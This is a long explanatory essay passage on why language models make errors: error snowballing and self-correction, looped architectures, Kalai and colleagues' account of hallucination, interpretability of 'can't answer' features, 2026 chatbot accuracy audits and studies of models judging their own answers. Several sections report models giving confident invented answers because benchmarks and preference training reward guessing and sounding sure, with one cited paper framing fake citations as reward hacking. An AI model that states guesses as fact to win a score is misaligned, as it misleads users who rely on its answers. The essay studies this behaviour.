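Snowballing can suggest that an answer cannot recover from a wrong token. On that assumption, if each step has a 1% chance of introducing an error, the chance of having made no errors is about 37% (0.99¹⁰⁰) after 100 steps and below 1% after 500.

*Rethinking External Slow-Thinking* (2025) supports a version of this argument with measurements on three small models solving GSM8K, a set of school word problems. It estimates how much information about the right answer each response carried, and finds that the loss of information grew more than proportionally with the response's length. But harder questions also tend to get longer responses, so some of the loss may be due to the difficulty of the questions. The weak point in the calculation is its assumption that a model never corrects an error.

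Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, tested that assumption. They had seven models begin solving mathematics problems and stopped each one after 100 tokens. Another model then planted an error in the working, for example by changing 1.5 to 15, or "60% of $5" to "60% more than $5". The original model then continued from the altered working as if it were its own, with no hint that it contained an error.

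On GSM8K, Cohere's small Command R7B fell from 88.0% correct to 10.8%, and Llama 3.3 70B fell from 96.4% to 43.1%. DeepSeek's R1, a much larger reasoning model, fell only from 96.4% to 89.3%, and it lost less than two percentage points on MATH-500. Some models corrected the errors silently, and others did so openly, as in "However, the problem states that the discount is 30%, not 50%."

An early error therefore ruined most of the small model's answers and few of R1's. R1 was both the largest model and one of only two trained for long reasoning, so this comparison can't show whether size or training mattered more. The other reasoning model, QwQ 32B Preview, recovered to 66.4% on GSM8K when the error was in its own working, but only to 24.0% when another model had written the opening. Silver and colleagues suspect that it needed text in a familiar style to start checking.

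These errors may have been unusually easy to catch. They came from a different model, and many contradicted a question still in the context. They also came early in the working, before the model had given an answer, whereas GPT-4's "No" was itself the answer. Zhang and colleagues still saw GPT-4 take back its answer in a few cases. They suggested training models on examples in which an apology and a correct solution follow a wrong one. Developers have since got similar behaviour mainly through reinforcement learning.

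An early mistake in written working can also lead to further mistakes. In one flight problem, GPT-3.5 wrote that there were three flights out of a city when there were two, so it went on to name a third that didn't exist. When GPT-4 still got an answer wrong after thinking step by step, it could nearly always reject the false step in a new session, though it hadn't done so while writing the answer.

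### Looped models

A looped model runs some of its layers more than once before it produces a token. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, which runs the same 22 layers twice and so works like a model with 44 layers. The second run takes more computation but adds no weights.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, reportedly works this way. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI researchers responded to the first reports by saying they had limited how far the model uses the technique. Latent Space, an AI newsletter that tested Astra before its release, calls it "lightly looped". *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. The post's author guesses from this that Astra has three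 or four loops. Some research models use many more, such as Huginn, which can run its loop 64 times.

Looping doesn't overturn the fixed-depth argument. He and colleagues point out that a model with a fixed number of loops still has a fixed depth, so it can't track a long enough sequence of cup swaps. The argument would fail only if the number of loops grew with the length of the question, and the loops would then serve the same purpose as a written chain of reasoning.

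Most real questions aren't endless sequences of swaps, and a modest increase in depth could help a great deal with short ones. In He and colleagues' small models, going from four layers to eight raised the number of rearrangements a model could follow from about 30 to about 110. A loop may help even more with facts. Biran and colleagues manually put a later state back into an earlier layer, as a looped model does on every pass, and this gave the model another chance to look something up.

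In September 2026, Subramani tested Astra with 24 homemade prompts, most of which chained together general-knowledge facts, and told it to give the answer in its first token. OpenAI's interface showed that the model used no reasoning tokens. One question required the model to identify the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, count the letters in his surname and name the element with that atomic number. Astra answered correctly every time, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so 30% of the time.

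Subramani then made the chain longer. When the question described Belgrade only as the national capital farthest down the Danube, Astra was right 70% of the time and Sol was never right. When the question also described the Danube only as the longest river through Albert Einstein's birthplace, Astra's score dropped to 20%.

Subramani suspects that looping accounts for much of the improvement, because it lets the model return to the early layers where it stores many of its facts. That fits Biran and colleagues' findings well, but Astra also differs from Sol in other ways, and nobody outside OpenAI can switch the loops off and compare. Subramani says OpenAI attributes the improvement to Astra's greater general intelligence, not its looping, but objects that this doesn't really explain it, since something specific must allow the model to fit more steps into a pass.

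Whatever the cause, Astra can do far less when it answers at once than when it can work through a problem first. Latent Space reports that Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest version of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics. But it got the Einstein question wrong in 16 of 20 attempts when answering at once. Subramani thinks a person who knew the relevant facts could answer that question in under two minutes.

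## Questions about little-known people and why models guess with confidence

Writing out the steps helps a model decide whether a number is prime, but it doesn't help with a stranger's birthday. The model either learned the date in training or has to guess. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, then a leading open model, for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author. They told it to give the day and month only if it knew them. In three attempts it gave 03-07, 15-06 and 01-01, all wrong, since Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

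Anyone who asked only once would have seen a single, precise date. Only the three together show that the model was guessing.

Researchers call a plausible but false answer from a language model a hallucination. Kalai and colleagues, three of whom worked at OpenAI, give two causes. Training on text produces a model that guesses when it lacks a fact, and developers then grade models in a way that favours guessing over saying "I don't know".

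### How error-free text can train a model to make errors

A base model is a language model that has been trained to predict the next token but has not yet been post-trained into an assistant. It can copy mistakes from its training text, but Kalai and colleagues prove that it would make some errors even if every statement in that text were true.

Their proof compares producing a statement with judging one. Take all the plausible statements of some kind, such as claims about people's birthdays, and divide them into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. Then make a test in which half the statements come from the training text and half are errors picked at random. A language model can take this test without further training, because it gives every statement a probability. A statement counts as "valid" if its probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and as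 an "error" if not. Kalai and colleagues show that

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is how often the model makes an error when it generates text. The misclassification rate is the share of test statements it sorts wrongly.

A model can fail the test in two ways, and each adds to its error rate. Some errors may get a probability above the threshold, so the model will also produce them fairly often. Some valid statements may fall below the threshold. The model gives these very little probability, at most |V|/|E| in total, although they may make up a large part of the training text. If the model puts about as much probability below the threshold as the training text does, most of the probability missing from those valid statements must have gone to errors.

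δ measures how far that last condition fails. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and the share of the training text they make up. Ordinary next-token training tends to keep δ small, which is a weak form of calibration. If the model gave those statements too much probability as a group, scaling down their probabilities would improve its predictions, so training pushes those probabilities down.

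A birthday question has 364 wrong dates and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know", so the ratio of valid replies to wrong ones, |V|/|E|, is about 0.5%. If the model misclassifies 10% of the test statements, it must give wrong answers at a rate of at least 19.5% minus δ. If it does no better than chance on the test, the minimum rises to 99.5% minus δ, close to the error rate of someone picking dates at random.

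The inequality is useful only when there are many more wrong answers than right ones. A yes-or-no question has just one wrong answer, so |V|/|E| is at least 1 and the minimum falls to zero or below. Kalai and colleagues have a separate result for multiple-choice questions, including those with only two options.

These guesses come from fitting the model to its training text, not from generating text one token at a time. Kalai and colleagues argue that, statistically, producing one word at a time matters no more for a model than it does for a human speaker. A network that wrote whole passages at once would face the same limit if it learned from the same text. Token-by-token generation does explain why nothing forces a model to check its guess.

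Some errors come from how a model processes text rather than from missing facts. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. The right answer is 1. The word was in the question, but the model processes it as a few tokens, such as D, EEP, SEE and K, rather than as separate letters. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 spelled the word out and counted correctly, so writing out the steps helps here.

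### Facts that appear once in the training text

For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, Kalai and colleagues can estimate the error rate from the training data. They call a question a singleton if it is answered exactly once in the data, perhaps in an obituary. The singleton rate is the number of singletons divided by the number of training examples. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, they expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

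The argument is about people whose birthdays the model has never read. It uses an estimation method devised by Alan Turing. Suppose a naturalist catches 100 butterflies, and 20 of them are the only ones of their species in the net. Turing's method estimates a 20% chance that the next butterfly will belong to a species the naturalist hasn't caught yet. In the same way, if 20% of the birthday statements in the training data are singletons, meaning that each is the only statement of that person's birthday, then about 20% of further statements from the same source will be about people whose birthdays the model has never seen. The model would have to guess those birthdays even if it had memorised every singleton.

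The full result subtracts some corrections:

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

N is the number of training examples, and |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. The result holds with at least 99% probability. With 100 million examples and a singleton rate of 20%, the error rate must be at least 18%, less δ. With only 10,000 examples, the third term subtracts about 90 percentage points, so the formula gives no useful minimum. Kalai and colleagues also show that, with enough data, a calibrated model can get its error rate down to about the singleton rate.

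The theorem assumes that each answer is random and unrelated to the others, which is roughly true of birthdays. It fits nationality less well, because a name often gives a clue. The theorem also assumes that users ask about people in the same proportions as the training text mentions them. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when the proportions differ. Large models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong, because it appears in many places.

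### Grading that gives nothing for "I don't know"

Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know" instead of guessing. The second part of Kalai and colleagues' explanation is that models still guess afterward because of how benchmarks score them. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for anything else, so a model that abstains scores the same as one that is wrong. Guessing can therefore raise a model's score but never lower it, as in an exam with no penalty for mistakes.

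Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions, each with four options, and both know 60 of the answers. The first leaves the other 40 blank and scores 60. The second guesses, gets about 10 of the 40 right and scores about 70. It looks better, though it knows no more and has given about 30 false answers.

Kalai and colleagues surveyed ten influential benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions), SWE-bench (software repair) and Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions). Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, uses a language model to grade answers from 1 to 10, but its instructions might still lead the grader to score a fair answer containing an invented fact above an honest refusal. Several of the other benchmarks also use language models as graders. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* adds that such graders favour long answers and often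 miss small factual errors in fluent ones.

Kalai and colleagues propose penalising wrong answers and stating the penalty in the question. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected score for answering is

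p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero when p(1 − t) is greater than (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. Answering is therefore worthwhile only when the chance of being right exceeds the stated threshold.

Setting t to 0 removes the penalty and gives the usual benchmark rule. With t at 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points. (The paper lists this penalty as 2, apparently a slip, since its own formula gives 3.)

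| Chance of being right | Expected score at t = 0 | Expected score at t = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 365 (a random date) | 0.003 | −2.99 |
| 30% | 0.30 | −1.80 |
| 60% | 0.60 | −0.60 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 |

At t = 0, even a random date earns a tiny fraction of a point on average. At t = 0.75, a model should leave a question blank if its answer has only a 60% chance of being right, even though that answer is more likely right than wrong. In the imaginary test, the model that left 40 questions blank would still score 60, while the one that guessed would drop from 70 to −20.

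Exams have long penalized wrong answers, including earlier versions of the American SAT and entrance exams in India. Researchers had also tried such penalties in specialist tests of hallucination. Kalai and colleagues want them in the main benchmarks, because a model that does well on a separate honesty test can still score worse on the benchmarks developers compete on. They also want the threshold to be explicit. Otherwise, whether a model scores higher by guessing or by abstaining could depend on a penalty it had no way to take into account.

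OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a web article about the same research, gives results for two of the company's 2025 models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. On accuracy alone, o4-mini scores two points higher, although it made nearly three times as many errors.

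With a penalty of 3 points per wrong answer, o4-mini would score −201 per 100 questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini would score −56. Both would have scored higher by abstaining every time. gpt-5-thinking-mini was right on only about 46% of the questions it chose to answer, so it was still guessing often. Neither model was told of any penalty, though, and either might have abstained more if it had been.

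### Objections to the explanation

Kalai and colleagues disagree with some researchers and journalists who have argued that hallucinations are inevitable, and their proof supports their position. A program with a database of answers and a calculator could answer the questions it covers and say "I don't know" to everything else. It would make no errors, but it would be badly calibrated in the sense of δ because it would say "I don't know" far more often than the training text does. The inequality applies to base models trained to match their text, and post-training can change that.

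A model that can search the web can look up a birthday, and Kalai and colleagues accept that search reduces hallucinations. But a search can fail to find the answer, and under the usual grading, guessing still scores better than answering "I don't know." Search also may not help with errors like the letter count, where the model already has all the information it needs.

A harder objection, raised in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), is that Kalai and colleagues name two causes of guessing, a model's inability to retrieve the fact and its incentive not to abstain, but don't separate their effects empirically. Their survey shows that benchmarks reward guessing, but not that this reward made a particular model guess. The SimpleQA results suggest that developers have some freedom to resist this incentive, since OpenAI released a model that abstained on half the questions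 when most leading benchmarks gave no credit for abstaining. But the model also scored slightly lower on accuracy, which is the drawback that Kalai and colleagues say discourages developers.

The proposed scoring also treats every reply as right, wrong or "I don't know". "Some time in autumn" would have been a true and fairly useful answer about Kalai's birthday, but the scheme has no obvious place for it. It doesn't distinguish a date that is off by one day from one that is off by six months, either. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this and defend the scheme as a practical improvement on marking everything right or wrong.

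The penalty can sensibly change a model's behaviour only if the model has some information about how likely it is to be right. Some of that information may come from recognising the name in the question.

### A default "can't answer" signal

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for this inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, the Anthropic model in the Texas and rabbit experiments. They gave it the opening "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", with a name it didn't recognise. Without the usual chat format, the model continued the text like a base model, with "pickleball" and an accurate description of the game. When they put it as a user's question instead, its reply was an apology that it couldn't find a definitive record of him.

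The researchers traced the apology to groups of features, patterns of activity inside the network that they can match to a meaning. One group, labelled "can't answer", appears to be active by default whenever a user asks the assistant something. Another responds to unfamiliar names and strengthens the first. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppress both groups, and the model replies "Basketball".

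Lindsey and colleagues tested this by changing the features directly. When they strengthened the "known answer" features during the question about Batkin, the model stopped apologising and named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they weakened those features during the question about Jordan, the model sometimes replied with a word such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

Contrary to the researchers' expectations, turning on the "unknown name" features didn't make the model refuse to answer about Jordan. Many of the changes also had to be very large compared with the features' normal activity to have an interesting effect. The researchers conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

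A familiar name can also suppress the signal to decline when the model doesn't have the answer. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he didn't write. When they asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher on their own team, it answered that it couldn't name one with confidence. For Karpathy, some of the "known answer" features were weakly active. When the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, Claude declined to answer about him too.

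The signal seems to respond partly to how familiar the person is, and a model can recognize someone without knowing the particular fact. It could fail most often for moderately well-known people. A complete stranger's name leaves the "can't answer" features on, and a celebrity's facts usually appear many times in the training text. Someone like Karpathy, or perhaps Kalai, may be familiar enough to get an answer while the fact in question is rare. This is a guess in Kalai's case, because Lindsey and colleagues traced Claude, not DeepSeek.

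A model recognises a name while reading the question, before it has an answer to test, so recognition can't be used to check whether a Karpathy paper in the answer is real or invented. Researchers have used trivia to study the separate question of whether a model has useful information about an answer it has already given.

### How far the tracing can be trusted

Ferrando and colleagues had earlier found features for known and unknown names in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, and showed that these features influence whether a model treats a question as answerable. Another researcher later tried a version of Anthropic's experiment on the same model. Boosting the features that were active for Jordan but not for Batkin raised the probability that Batkin plays basketball from 3.4% to 12.5%, making basketball the top answer, ahead of golf. Boosting the same features to five times their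 normal strength disrupted the output, and the probability fell to 1.6%.

This is only a partial replication. The experiment used a base model, which has no default refusal to suppress. The boosted features probably also included some for basketball, whereas Claude named sports seemingly at random. When the researcher switched off all 4,697 Jordan features, the probability of "basketball" for Jordan fell from 72.8% to 42.3%, but switching off the same number of random features lowered it by about as much. The experiment therefore didn't isolate a compact circuit for recognising names in Gemma, if it has one.

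*Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper on Anthropic's method, explains that the researchers trace a "replacement model", which replaces some of the original network with parts that are easier to interpret. The two models don't match perfectly, so a trace is a hypothesis about Claude. The researchers also changed features directly in Claude itself, and those experiments are stronger evidence.

Lindsey and colleagues write that their traces gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples come from those successes, and they think even these capture only a small fraction of what the model was doing. Their findings show that a known-name signal exists in one model from 2024 and can cause a hallucination, but not how many of its hallucinations start that way or whether current models work similarly.

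### Why a confident tone carries little information

Kalai and colleagues also asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" and said it was completed at Carnegie Mellon in 2002. DeepSeek gave a different title, from Harvard in 2005, and Llama gave a third, from MIT in 2007. The real dissertation is titled "Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning" and was completed at Carnegie Mellon in 2001.

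All three answers were wrong. ChatGPT's was clearly the closest, with the right university and a date only a year off, but a reader couldn't have known that from the wording. All three answers used the same specific, matter-of-fact style that people normally use to write about dissertations.

Much of this style probably comes from the training text. Encyclopaedias and obituaries state dates plainly, and a writer who doesn't know a birthday usually leaves it out instead of writing "I don't know". A model trained on such text learns how to state a birthday even when it hasn't learned the birthday itself. When Claude guessed pickleball for Batkin, it wrote the sentence in the same style as a true one.

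Post-training can reinforce confident guessing. In one common method, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns their preferences, and the language model learns to produce answers that the second model scores highly. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), these people often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. The language model can therefore earn a higher score by sounding sure, even if its answers are no more accurate.

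A model can say "I don't know" because of the role it has been given, even when it can produce the answer. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), which presents preliminary results, a researcher told Claude 3.5 Haiku to act as a preschool student and asked for the square root of 27. It replied that it didn't know and suggested playing with blocks. Without that instruction, it correctly answered 3√3. The role had strengthened some of the features behind "I don't know", but the model still answered in that role when asked for the square root of 25.

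Token probabilities can be more informative than tone, but post-training may affect them too. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 compared the model on multiple-choice questions before and after reinforcement learning. Before reinforcement learning, the probabilities GPT-4 gave to the options matched how often those options were right, but the match was clearly worse afterwards. Kalai and colleagues, who reprint the charts, suggest this is probably because next-token training rewards accurate probabilities, while reinforcement learning can reward something else.

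The charts don't measure how sure GPT-4 sounded in conversation. Worse calibration also isn't always a bad sign. Claude's apology about Batkin came from post-training, and by the measure δ, a model that abstains much more often than its training text does is less well calibrated than one that guesses. Abstaining is less likely to explain the GPT-4 result, because the test only let the model choose between A, B, C and D.

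Post-training has also reduced other kinds of hallucination, such as repeating conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. But its effects can reverse. Kalai and colleagues cite research by Gekhman and colleagues in which training a model on new facts lowered its hallucination rate at first and later raised it.

### How chatbots handle uncertainty in 2026

Longer reasoning doesn't reliably make models decline questions they can't answer. In 2024, OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* reported that the company's first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, declined to answer more often than GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. OpenAI suggested that they might be using the extra reasoning to recognise what they didn't know. But o4-mini, also a reasoning model, abstained on only 1% of the questions, while gpt-5-thinking-mini, another small OpenAI model, abstained on 52%.

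Developers also seem to make different choices. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports that Gemini models tended to give fuller answers, GPT models made fewer errors but left more out, and Claude models were more cautious overall. All of them did much better with web search than from memory.

*A benchmark for AI to build trust*, by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, describes a trial earlier in 2026 in which chatbots made dozens of major errors when assessing false claims. Some of the companies behind the chatbots replied that Full Fact had used developer access or out-of-date models, which most people don't use. That is a reasonable complaint about the scores, though businesses build products on developer access.

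The charity then asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October 2026, gives the first results for 22 questions, from simple facts to voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Fact-checkers scored the answers by hand for accuracy, openness about uncertainty and sources, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report on the results, lists the chatbots as Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok.

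Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the main false claims connected with the more sensitive questions. But some presented old information as current or missed a change in policy, and several gave rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied in all four nations. In a handful of cases, a chatbot gave clearly inconsistent answers over time, which a person who asked only once could not have noticed.

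Errors about outdated rules differ from the one about Kalai's birthday. A rule that applied for years before it changed may appear in the training text thousands of times, so it is the opposite of a singleton. If current chatbots have anything like Claude's "known answer" features, an outdated rule might well activate them. Training a model to abstain on unfamiliar subjects would then do little to stop it from giving an old rule as current. The model would need to look up the date.

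The Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, tested language models on questions about government services. According to Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*, the models attempted every question and rarely admitted to not knowing. The institute also found that the quality of the answers varied widely, with a "long tail" of poor ones. Showing a model some example answers made its replies shorter but less accurate.

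Error rates for current chatbots depend heavily on what counts as an error. In May 2026, Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* reported that Forum AI had asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error. But in an audit described in Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI*, the best of six chatbots correctly answered more than 90% of questions about the same day's news.

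The two results may be closer than they look. A long answer contains many separate claims, and one mistake is enough to put it among the 36%. If an answer contains 15 claims, each with an independent 97% chance of being right, about 37% of such answers will contain an error. A false claim will usually have the same tone as the true ones.

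## Trivia questions and what a model can tell about its own finished answer

The model might be able to tell that a claim is false after writing it, even if the claim sounds just like a true one. People can sometimes do this. Someone who can't remember the capital of Australia might suggest Auckland, then realise this must be wrong because Auckland is in New Zealand.

In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar ability in language models. One of the five researchers, all at Google DeepMind, was Nathaniel Daw, who had earlier distinguished first-order from second-order confidence with Stephen Fleming. A model's token probability comes from the same numbers that picked its answer, so the team wanted to know whether the model also has a partly separate signal of whether the answer is right. They chose trivia because a one-word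 answer includes no working that the model could check for mistakes.

### An answer, a verdict and a second answer

The main experiment used Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, and 7,227 general-knowledge questions from the TriviaQA collection. It had three phases, each with its own prompt.

In the first phase, the model gave a short answer, typically one to three tokens long, and chose one of ten confidence labels from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The prompt told it not to give reasoning. In the second phase, the model saw the question again, followed by "Your answer:" and the answer it had given. It had to reply Y or N to say whether the answer was correct. The third prompt added this verdict and asked what the model believed the correct answer was.

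The software always took the likeliest token, so the model couldn't improve on its first answer through a lucky random draw.

Gemma got 75.5% of the questions right on the first attempt. It endorsed 98% of its correct answers, but also 68% of its wrong ones. Its accuracy rose to 79.2% on the second attempt.

### What an endorsement is worth

Those percentages describe how the model judges answers already known to be right or wrong. A user, however, sees the model's verdict and wants to know whether the answer is right. For every 1,000 questions, Gemma's rates work out roughly as follows.

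| | Model says yes | Model says no | All answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 740 | 15 | 755 |
| Wrong | 167 | 78 | 245 |
| Share wrong | 18% | 84% | 24.5% |

Before the check, an answer had a 24.5% chance of being wrong. That chance falls only to about 18% if the model endorses the answer, but rises to about 84% if the model rejects it. The user therefore learns a lot from a rejection and little from an endorsement.

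This is because a "yes" multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by 0.98/0.68, or about 1.4, which raises them from roughly 3 to 1 to a little over 4 to 1. A check that returned "yes" equally often for right and wrong answers would leave the odds unchanged. A "no" multiplies the odds that the answer is wrong by 0.32/0.02, or about 16.

If a developer hid every answer that the model rejected in this check, users would lose about 9% of the answers, most of them wrong, but they would still see two-thirds of the errors.

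The value of a verdict also depends on how often the model is right. If a model with the same two endorsement rates got 95% of questions right, about 3.5% of its endorsed answers would be wrong, compared with 5% of all its answers. Only 46% of its rejected answers would be wrong, so discarding them all would lose more right answers than wrong ones. A more accurate model would probably have different endorsement rates, but interpreting its verdicts would still require knowing both rates and its accuracy.

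The team repeated the experiment with Qwen 2.5 7B, a smaller model that got 58.5% of its questions right. Qwen endorsed 95% of its correct answers and about half of its wrong ones. Its endorsements were therefore somewhat more useful than Gemma's, since 27% of the answers it endorsed were wrong, compared with 41.5% of all its answers. About 88% of the answers it rejected were wrong.

A "no" isn't always so informative. The researchers also tested Gemma on MNLI, where a model has to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). The neutral cases were the only ones in which Gemma often rejected its own answers. It got 59.4% of these cases right. It endorsed 55% of those correct answers and 34% of the wrong ones, so an answer it rejected was as likely to be right as wrong.

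### Where the better second answers came from

Gemma usually acted on its verdict, changing 97% of the wrong answers it had rejected, compared with 27% of those it had endorsed. The verdict was a real check because it could conflict with the answer and affect the model's next response.

The model often failed to fix errors it had detected. When it replaced a wrong answer, the new one was right only about a third of the time, whether or not it had marked the old one wrong. It changed 856 wrong answers, including 328 it had just marked right, so its single-letter verdict evidently didn't reflect all of its uncertainty.

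The gain of 3.7 percentage points may not all come from checking. The first prompt forbade reasoning but the third didn't, and the second answers often included some, which could have helped by itself. The added reasoning also made the answers harder to mark. GPT-4o, which scored them, agreed with exact text matching on 93% of first answers but only 84% of second answers. The improvement is probably real, but its exact size is uncertain. The result also doesn't tell us much about reasoning tasks, where asking a model to revise can lower its accuracy.

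### What stated confidence predicts

The researchers compared stated confidence with token probability using AUROC. This score is how often a randomly chosen answer that the model endorsed has higher confidence than a randomly chosen answer that it rejected. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

Stated confidence and token probability were about equally good at separating Gemma's correct answers from its wrong ones, with scores of 0.74 and 0.76. They differed much more in how well they predicted the verdict. Among wrong answers, stated confidence was a fair predictor of which errors the model would catch, with a score of 0.737, while token probability scored 0.481 and had no predictive value.

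Kumaran and colleagues conclude that a model's stated confidence draws on a partly separate, second-order signal. Their result rules out the simplest alternative, that stated confidence is just the model's token probability put into words.

But the model produces both the confidence label and the verdict, so they could agree with each other without tracking the truth especially well. Kumaran tested this in a separate paper, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026). Models answered questions and rated their confidence. Later, they chose between giving that answer to an imaginary user and replying "I don't know". They had not been told about this choice when they gave the rating.

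The first tests used four models without extended reasoning, including GPT-4o and Gemma 4 31B, and two sets of multiple-choice questions. In nearly every case, stated confidence predicted whether the model would stand by its answer better than it predicted whether the answer was right. The difference was as large as 0.26 in AUROC. Token probability mostly predicted both outcomes about equally well, and it predicted correctness better than stated confidence did.

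Kumaran then removed the part of stated confidence that token probability explained. The remainder still predicted the model's decision, but its ability to predict correctness fell to near chance. In four reasoning models, confidence also predicted the decision better than it predicted correctness, on tests that included very hard questions.

A statement such as "I'm 90% sure" may therefore be closer to "I would stand by this" than to an estimate of accuracy. Willingness to stand by an answer is still related to accuracy, since every model abstained more often after a wrong answer than after a right one, though in one case by only about 3 percentage points. On one of the question sets, more than 98% of Gemma 4's numerical ratings were 100, so they were little help in telling right answers from wrong ones.

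### A signal at the end of the answer

In the prompt for the second phase, the model's answer is followed by a line break, which is a token. When a language model processes a token, it can't use any text that comes later. At the line break, it has therefore read the question and the complete answer but not the instruction to verify. Anything in its internal state at that point that predicts the verdict must have formed before the model read that instruction.

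*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, found that models store confidence information at this token and retrieve it later, when they have to give a rating. The new experiment tested whether the same token also holds information about errors.

The researchers used a linear probe, which is a simple formula fitted to the network's internal numbers. Gemma's state at the line break consists of 5,376 numbers, h. The probe gives each one a weight, w, adds up the results with a constant, b, and turns the total into a probability:

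P(model will say yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·h + b)))

They fitted the weights on some of the questions and tested them on the rest. At layer 30 of 62, the probe predicted the coming verdict almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.986. Among wrong answers it scored 0.958, compared with 0.715 for stated confidence and token probability combined. A similar formula that used only the words and lengths of the questions and answers did little better than chance.

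These scores measure how well the probe predicts the model's verdict on its answer, not how well the model detects errors. The probe also predicts the verdict when the model is about to accept a wrong answer. Its output had a correlation of 0.91 with the strength of the verdict, but only 0.46 with whether the answer was right.

The researchers also trained a probe to predict which wrong answers the model could fix. Among the errors that Gemma went on to change, stated confidence and the strength of the verdict did not predict which new answers would be right. The probe scored 0.614, only slightly better than chance. It scored higher in other tests, including 0.862 on the neutral MNLI cases. Kumaran and colleagues take this as evidence that the model has information about whether it can produce a better answer, but the evidence from Gemma's own trivia errors is fairly weak.

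### Testing whether the model uses the signal

A probe can find information that the model never uses. To test whether the model uses such information, the researchers altered the network's internal state while it judged 1,000 of its answers. They first replaced the internal state at each answer's tokens with an average taken from other questions, which removed the information about which answer it was judging. They measured how well the model separated right answers from wrong ones with d′ ("d-prime"), which is zero when there is no separation. The replacement reduced d′ from 1.17 to 0.09.

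They then restored the original state at one token and one layer at a time. Restoring the line break at layer 30 raised d′ to 0.89, recovering about three-quarters of the loss. Restoring the next token had no effect at any layer, even though a probe could also read the upcoming verdict from that token.

Removing the signal from the line break alone did not impair error detection, apparently because the last token of the answer carries much of the same information. At layer 27, erasing the state at that token lowered d′ from 1.20 to 0.82, and erasing the states at both positions lowered it to 0.31. The model can therefore use the line break to detect errors but doesn't depend on it. Qwen showed the same pattern.

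The restored state at the line break may contain an evaluation the model has already made, or a copy of the answer that later layers then evaluate. The researchers regard the line break as a cleaner place to study the model's evaluation because it isn't part of the answer, but the model has read the answer by then and could carry a copy of it there. The probe results make an early evaluation more plausible, but the restoration experiment can't fully separate the two explanations.

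### Does a model favour its own answers?

Gemma may have endorsed so many of its errors because they were its own. To explore this, Kumaran and colleagues had Gemma judge wrong answers it hadn't produced. For each of 1,929 questions, GPT-4o wrote one plausible wrong answer, one that was on topic but clearly wrong, and one from an unrelated field. The prompt presented each as "The candidate's answer".

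Gemma endorsed 31% of the plausible answers, 11% of the clearly wrong ones and 2% of the unrelated ones. On the same questions, it endorsed 59% of its own errors.

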